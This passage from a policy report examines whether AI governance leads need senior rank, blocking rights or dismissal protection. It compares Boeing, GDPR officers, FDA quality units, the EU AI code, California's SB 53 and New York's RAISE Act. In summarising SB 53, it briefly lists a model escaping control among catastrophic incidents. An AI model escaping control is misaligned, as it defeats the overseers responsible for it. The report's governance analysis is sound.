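Boeing changed its reporting lines after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its engineers had reported to managers in separate business units, such as Commercial Airplanes, according to FlightGlobal. The executives responsible for selling and delivering aircraft therefore also managed the engineers who designed them. Boeing's board recommended that all engineers report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive (Boeing, 2019).

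Boeing moved 50,000 engineers in September 2019, according to its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022). Beth Pasztor, the head of a new safety organisation, was to report jointly to the chief engineer and to a safety committee of the board (Boeing, 2019). On paper, she could take concerns to the board without going through management, which few AI governance leads can do.

The reorganisation also affected more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect production on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Boeing pays these "unit members", but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules even when doing so delays an aircraft. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of this unit from the design engineers and business units.

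On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The accident damaged Boeing's claim to have reformed, but it is weak evidence about reporting lines. The immediate problem was factory work and missing records: workers had opened the plug at the factory and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. An engineer with better access to the chief executive could have objected only if she had known the bolts were missing.

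Congress had ordered a review of the company's safety culture, which outside experts began ten months before the accident (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, 2024). They read more than 4,000 pages of documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Their February 2024 report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, is much better evidence of what the new structure achieved than the door plug accident.

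The panel concluded that the changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. A company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could take part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA, which the panel thought could erode her independence.

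Subtle retaliation remained possible through salaries and furlough rankings, which affect who loses work in a downturn. Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently after they raised concerns, or had given them assignments they had not asked for. Managers could also end up investigating safety reports from within their own chain of command. Employees still preferred to take problems to their managers because they doubted that the official reporting system was anonymous. The company did not consistently record what managers heard.

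Even the regulator's authority did not always protect a unit member's decision. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. A company that loses an argument with its own reviewer may win it by going to the reviewer's superiors. At Alder, the head of product could likewise get an exception from the chief executive before the AI governance lead knew about the request.

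Rank still mattered at Boeing. Pilots had no seat at some of the highest-level meetings, and some interviewees thought that whether executives listened to pilots depended on the executive. The panel recommended giving the top pilot more authority. A promotion might help in this case, because the pilots' difficulty was partly that they were absent from those meetings.

The review panel relied mainly on interviews and had no equivalent study from before 2019, so it could not measure how much the reorganisation had improved matters. When it asked Boeing for figures on whether the company's measures to protect unit members were working, Boeing provided none. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the regulator accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

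### Pay can pull a senior objector towards the launch

Promotion often changes the form of a person's pay as well as the amount. An AI governance lead who joins the executive team may start to receive much of her pay in shares, like the colleagues whose plans she reviews.

Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu studied a similar promotion in *Executive Lawyers* (2016). Of the listed American companies they examined, 44 per cent had a lawyer among their executive officers. The study compared companies before and after they added a lawyer to the executive team with companies that made no such change. Adding a lawyer was associated with 50 per cent fewer compliance breaches and 32 per cent fewer monitoring failures.

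These effects are large and closer to an AI governance lead's work than a bank's share price is. But the selection problem in the bank studies applies here too, because a company might promote its lawyer after a scandal, when it is already tightening its procedures.

Morse, Wang and Wu also found that strong equity incentives weakened the benefit. Lawyers whose pay depended more on the share price appeared to put more effort into business strategy and less into preventing breaches.

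Suppose Alder's AI governance lead owns $1 million of the company's shares, and delaying Steward would certainly reduce their price by 2 per cent, costing her $20,000. Launching on time carries a 10 per cent chance of a scandal that would reduce the price by 15 per cent, an expected loss of $15,000. Her expected loss is therefore $5,000 smaller if Steward launches on time, however much the forged invoices cost customers. If the chance of a scandal were 20 per cent, her expected loss from launching would be $30,000, and the same shares would give her a reason to object. Equity therefore gives a governance lead a reasonably good incentive to object to harms that would hurt the company, but a poor one when the harms fall mainly on others.

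Research on general counsels, who head companies' legal departments, found that companies whose general counsel was among the five best-paid officers had more aggressive accounting and lower-quality financial reports. These lawyers still played an important part in keeping their companies within accounting rules. One reading is that generous pay makes a lawyer more flexible on matters of judgement but not willing to break a clear rule. An AI governance lead has to make many judgements and has few clear rules, so pay may influence her more than it influences a lawyer.

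This seems to conflict with the bank research, in which Ellul and Yerramilli treated a chief risk officer's place among the five best-paid executives as a sign of strength. High pay can show that a company values someone, but it can also give that person a reason to agree with colleagues. The form of pay may partly reconcile the findings, because Ellul and Yerramilli left shares and options out of their measure of relative pay. Alder could pay its lead as much as the head of product, but mostly in salary, with any bonus set by the directors and based on the quality of her reviews.

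The pay of the executives who receive the objection matters too. The FAA's panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of Boeing's annual bonus award in 2022. Executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for long-term awards, but that is a much weaker condition than delivering a safe aircraft. If Alder's head of product would lose 4 per cent of his bonus over a safety failure and 30 per cent over a missed launch, a well-designed salary for the governance lead would do little to make him receptive to her objection.

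### Protection from dismissal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives data protection officers stronger safeguards than most internal advisers have. Many organisations must appoint one to advise on how they use personal data and monitor whether they comply with the law. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and takes no instructions about how to do the job. The organisation must provide the necessary resources and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

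The officer has no general right to block a product. If Steward handled European customers' data, Alder would have to seek the officer's advice on a formal assessment of any high risks to their privacy, but it could reject that advice. But the officer can deal directly with the privacy regulator, which can order Alder to stop using the data. An executive who overrules the officer therefore has to consider how the regulator would view the decision.

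The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, reported in January 2024 on how well the role of data protection officer works. Twenty-five regulators had gathered more than 17,000 responses from organisations and officers. Most officers said that they received no instructions on how to do their tasks, and that their organisations consulted them and generally followed their opinions. But the regulators also found that some officers had too little time or money, had other duties that conflicted with the role, or did not report regularly to top management.

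The responses are more encouraging than most of the interviews with AI ethics staff, though people answering a regulator's questions have good reason to say they comply with the law. An officer's opinion may also be easy to follow when it is mild. The board's report is better evidence that a legal right to reach top management does not ensure regular contact with it. An officer who spends one day a week on data protection may have little to report, even if the chief executive is willing to listen.

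The ban on dismissal is also limited, because it covers only dismissal for doing the job. An employer can still remove an officer for another reason, or claim to have done so. Some countries give officers more protection. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer during a reorganisation that moved the work to an outside provider. German law required just cause for such a dismissal, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that countries may impose this stricter condition. The case matters to AI companies because, as at OpenAI, a reorganisation can remove a safety post without anyone having to criticise the person in it.

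The case of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, also shows how hard it is to prove an employer's reason for a dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in January. She had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a male colleague's complaint of sex discrimination and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. Beiermeister said the discrimination allegation was false.

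The public facts do not establish which account is right, and timing alone proves little. People who oppose a product can also face unrelated complaints, and a company has to be able to act on justified ones. Still, her title of vice-president evidently gave her no special job security. If colleagues think OpenAI might have dismissed her for objecting, they may expect the same to happen to them and become more cautious, even if they don't know the real reason.

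Even if she had been protected like a data protection officer, OpenAI could still have argued that the dismissal was unrelated to her work. A stronger rule would require someone outside the management chain to examine the evidence before a safety lead leaves. At Alder, the chief executive might have to show the board's risk committee why he wanted to dismiss the AI governance lead, and the committee could hear from her privately. This would protect her from a hasty dismissal, although directors who trusted the chief executive might accept his reasons.

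### A right to reject

Federal manufacturing rules require drug companies in the United States to give some of their staff a blocking right. Each company must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Before a batch goes on sale, the company must test whether it meets specifications, including the identity and strength of the active ingredient. The unit also reviews the production records, and the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. The company must reject a batch that fails, but it may be able to reprocess the material and test it again.

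This authority does not depend on the rank of the person who uses it. Suppose a specification requires tablets to contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the stated dose, and a batch contains 91 per cent. A junior chemist can report the result, and the head of manufacturing cannot make the batch acceptable by arguing that customers are waiting. He can ask whether the laboratory made a mistake, but the company then has to investigate and record what it finds.

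Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, regularly find quality units that have not followed their own procedures or have released drugs without adequate investigation. A manager who cannot overrule a failed test may press the laboratory to repeat it until it passes. The right to reject therefore depends on honest records and on an inspector who may later read them.

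Research on share trading by company insiders suggests that requiring someone's approval can restrain people more than a general rule does. Many companies restrict when executives can trade the company's shares. Insiders generally made higher profits on trades within the restricted periods, which suggests that the restrictions alone did not stop them from using private information. Profits were substantially lower where the general counsel also had to approve each trade. Companies that require approval may have more honest executives to begin with, but the finding is consistent with people behaving differently when a particular colleague has to approve what they do.

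An AI company could copy the signature easily. Copying the specification is harder.

| | Batch of an approved drug | New AI model or product |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers compare it with | A formula and limits the regulator has already accepted | Often only the previous model, which had different abilities |
| Typical test | Measure the dose and check for impurities | Try a sample of the tasks and attacks that users might attempt |
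| Conditions after release | Much the same for every batch | Users find new purposes, and attackers change their methods |
| Who weighed the benefits against the harm | The regulator, before the first sale | Usually the company, at the release decision |

The last row shows the most important difference. The FDA decides whether a medicine is worth its side effects when it approves the drug, so the company's quality unit only has to check that each new batch matches what the FDA approved. An AI governance lead usually has to judge both whether the product works as described and whether anyone should release it.

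Tests of AI are also harder to interpret. Alder's lead asked for a repeat test in which Steward paid no forged invoices. Suppose the test used 200 forgeries. If Steward's true error rate were 1.5 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). A pass would therefore make an error rate much above 1.5 per cent unlikely, but it would not show that the rate is zero. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, if Steward received 100,000 forged invoices a year, it would pay 1,500 of them. Forgers would also try new designs after the launch, so the test might not represent what Steward would face.

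AI companies have some fairly clear criteria, such as the threshold that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra. But that threshold describes a dangerous ability in words, whereas a drug specification usually gives a number and a method for measuring it.

Some parts of an AI release are more like a drug batch, because a reviewer can check them against a fixed requirement. She can check whether the model on the company's servers is the one the testers examined, whether the promised safeguards are switched on, and whether every compulsory test is complete. At Alder, she can also check whether Steward paid more forged invoices than a written limit allows. A junior employee could hold the right to block the launch if any of these checks fails. Seniority matters more for the remaining questions, such as whether unattended payment is worth the risk to customers, because nobody can settle those by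 comparing a result with a limit.

Alder would have to set the limit and decide who could grant an exception in January, before anyone knew how Steward would perform. If the head of product could raise the limit from zero to ten forged payments in late May, the reviewer would have to approve a product that had made nine.

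## What position do laws and codes require?

None of the main rules for companies that build the most advanced AI models gives an AI governance lead the right to stop a release. The European Union's code of practice calls for a senior executive who is separate from research and product. California and New York leave the structure to each company but can fine it for breaking its own published safety rules. A policy for US government agencies comes closest to giving someone the right to block a release, but it covers only the AI that those agencies use.

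| Rule | Status | Must there be a responsible person? | Required rank or reporting line | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; July 2025 | Yes, for each of four duties | An executive separate from research and product | The company may release only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | None | Whatever the company's own framework gives |
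| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Replaced in March 2026 | Yes | "Senior personnel" | A ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Only contacts for the regulator | None | Whatever the company's own framework gives |
| US policy on chief AI officers | March 2024; revised April 2025 | Yes | Senior executive at large agencies | The officer can refuse to waive required safeguards |
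| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; December 2023 | Yes | Someone must report to top management | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; January 2023 | Yes | None | Executives answer for the decision |

### The European code separates safety from product

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. Its code of practice offers one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's chapter on these duties, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

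The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, watches over the whole process.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and product manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks that work and has charge of risk assessments.
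- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the process is adequate.

An AI governance lead would normally have the support and monitoring role. The chapter requires her to belong to the company's executive management, and she "must not also be responsible for" research or product development. It does not specify whom she reports to. Smaller companies also need an executive in this role, but they do not have to keep it separate from research or product development.

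The code makes the heads of research and product responsible for a model's risks, so a head of product cannot treat a dangerous model as the governance lead's problem. This may reduce the moral licensing that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suspected at banks.

These arrangements are optional, even for companies that sign the code. A company that adopts all of them is "presumed" to have allocated responsibility properly, but it may choose another structure and defend it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers. OpenAI has signed the code, but its vice-president of research and safety could not fill the separate role because she also runs research. OpenAI may have given the role to another executive or chosen a different arrangement.

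The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to "only proceed" with a release if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It does not specify who makes that determination. By the time of launch, the company must also send the AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes how it made the decision. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, but an interim version covering both points is still due at once.

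Signatories also agree to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. That commitment might have helped Jan Leike's team at OpenAI more than a higher title for him, because the team sometimes struggled to get computing power.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety and security chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 signatories of the code in September 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced it would not sign, according to *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025). The chapter matters to fewer companies than the list suggests, because many signatories do not build models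 advanced enough to carry systemic risk.

Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show compliance in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information, seek access to models and order recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were four months old in December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will challenge a company over who holds which job.

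### California enforces a company's own promises

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their approach to "instituting internal governance practices" and to reviewing their risk assessments when they decide whether to deploy a model. They do not have to appoint a safety lead of any seniority.

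But Alder does have to follow the framework it publishes. If that framework said the AI governance lead must approve every release, launching without her approval would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

Enforcement also gives Alder's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Alder could also take away the lead's right to approve releases. It would have 30 days to publish this material change and the reasons for it, so customers might not learn of it until the model was on sale.

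The fine is small compared with what a delay might cost. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $19 million every two weeks. If a new model would bring in a tenth of that, launching two weeks late would postpone $1.9 million in revenue, nearly twice the largest fine for a single violation. Bad publicity and the risk of further violations may worry the company more than the fine.

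SB 53 gives some employees a way to reach the directors. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure. It must also share disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the disclosure.

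The channel covers violations of the act and any "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. Steward's nine forged invoices would be far below this threshold.

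The law also forbids retaliation against these employees. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule would help employees in disputes over an employer's motive, but it probably wouldn't help Ryan Beiermeister in her dispute with OpenAI, because her objection concerned erotic content.

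The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the quarterly updates to the board but finds several weaknesses in the law. It does not protect contractors, who often do safety testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she has a good-faith concern, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause" for her belief. If her identity leaks, she could therefore have no claim under this part of the law even though she used the channel properly.

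### New York drops its requirement for senior staff

New York came closer to requiring a senior role. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the act as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. Large developers had to write a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The act did not define "senior" or give these personnel any power over a release. It did forbid a company to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

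Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law and omits both the senior personnel provision and the ban.

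Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles internal governance practices, and must comply with its own framework. It must also give the regulator the names of three contacts, who may be of any rank. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final act omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it does not create a channel to the directors, as California's law does.

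The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is preparing to enforce it. The state's financial regulator opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

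*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) also allows the regulator to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The regulator could perhaps use this power to make companies disclose who approves releases, but requiring them to put a senior person in charge would be much harder to justify as a reporting requirement.

### Federal agencies and voluntary standards

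The clearest seniority rule applies to the US government. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies are run, told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. The officer must hold a senior executive post at large agencies and at least a GS-15 post, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, at smaller ones. The 2024 memorandum also called for officers to be "positioned highly enough" to deal regularly with an agency's leaders. A new administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the role and the seniority rule.

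Many agencies complied by giving the title to someone who already had a senior job. At the Department of Homeland Security, Eric Hysen became chief AI officer in 2023 while remaining chief information officer, and the State Department combined the role with that of chief data officer. These people had the required rank and knew their agencies well. But a chief information officer who is also chief AI officer may have to judge their own office's systems, and the policy has no equivalent of the European separation rule.

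Agencies must meet minimum safeguards, including testing before use, for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and the officer must consult other officials and give written reasons. This unusual power resembles the power over waivers that the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's engineers to have.

Companies may also choose to follow general standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires top management to assign responsibilities, including responsibility for reporting to them on how well the management system works. It also requires a process for raising concerns. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends clear, documented roles and makes executives responsible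 for decisions about AI risk. Neither document sets a rank for the AI governance lead, and a company can follow both while giving the lead only the right to advise.

### Can the lead get a two-week delay?

Suppose Alder is now large enough for the European and American rules to apply, and has signed the European code. It is about to release a new model. The AI governance lead wants two more weeks to test whether the model can attack computer networks without human help, but the vice-president of product refuses.

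| Rule | Can she stop the release? | Can she appeal? | Does her objection go on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Not alone, but Alder must first find the risks acceptable | A board committee oversees the process; she has no guaranteed right to address it | Perhaps, in Alder's account to the AI Office of how it decided |
| SB 53 | Only if Alder's framework lets her | Yes, through the anonymous channel, if she believes the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if she uses the channel |
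| RAISE Act, as first signed | No, but the release would be illegal if the risk were unreasonable | No | Alder must keep the test results, but not her objection |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Only if Alder's framework lets her | No | No |
| US policy, if she worked at an agency | Yes, if a required test is unfinished and she refuses a waiver | Informally, to the agency's leaders | Only if she grants a waiver, with her reasons |
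| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Through Alder's own process for concerns | Yes, if she uses that process |
| NIST framework | No | No | Only if Alder chooses to record it |

She has the strongest case under the European code if she is the executive in charge of risk assessments. She can then tell the vice-president that Alder has not yet found the risks acceptable, because her assessment is incomplete. He might answer that the existing tests are sufficient, and the code does not determine which of them is right. But Alder would have to explain its decision to the AI Office, and the chief executive may not want to tell it that the company launched despite the objection of the executive in charge of risk assessments.

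California's reporting channel suits this dispute less well. She wants more time because she does not know whether the model is dangerous, so she may struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger. Anonymity would not protect her much, since the vice-president knows she asked for the delay.

The channel may also be too slow. If Alder passes disclosures to its directors every 90 days, a disclosure made on a random day has about a 16 per cent chance (14 out of 90) of reaching them within the two weeks. Alder could pass it on sooner, but the law does not require this. She could go to the attorney general instead, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law.

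The federal officer can insist on the delay only because testing is compulsory. If she had finished every required test and wanted two extra weeks as a precaution, she could only advise it, like the others. The same is true in California and New York when a company writes specific tests into its framework.

### Should the law prescribe rank?

A rule about rank would matter most at companies whose executives do not want a strong AI governance lead, because those companies may give the lead a senior position only if a law requires it. Companies that already value safety may do so anyway. Regulators can also check rank in an afternoon by reading an organisation chart, but they might need months of interviews to find out whether executives listen to the lead.

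A rule could also protect the post when a company reorganises. Under a law with the European code's separation rule, OpenAI could still have reorganised, but it would have had to keep at least one executive who was responsible for risk and not for research or product.

The main argument against a seniority rule is that companies can comply without giving the lead any influence. The Dodd–Frank Act's requirement for chief risk officers did not measurably reduce bank risk, though the evidence is thin. Federal agencies met their seniority rule mostly by adding a title to an existing job. Under New York's original wording, the person appointed would have been responsible for compliance without any power to secure it, so executives could have blamed her for a release she had opposed.

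Companies also differ too much for one structure to suit all of them. Requiring the lead to report to the chief executive changes little at a small company, while strict separation at a large developer could cut reviewers off from the research. The European code handles this fairly well. It separates only one executive from research and product, and lets the company put other safety staff wherever they are most useful. Even that separation is optional, so a company can choose another design whether or not it has a good reason.

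On this evidence, a law that prescribes only a title would probably achieve little. Separation from product is more promising. So is a rule about what happens after a refusal, but none of these laws contains one. A law could require Alder to send the lead's written request and the vice-president's reply to the board's risk committee before the launch. Alder could choose any structure, and its executives would still make the decision. The directors might side with management every time, and a lead who expected that might stop putting her requests in writing. But the directors would learn of the request for two weeks while there was still time to grant it.
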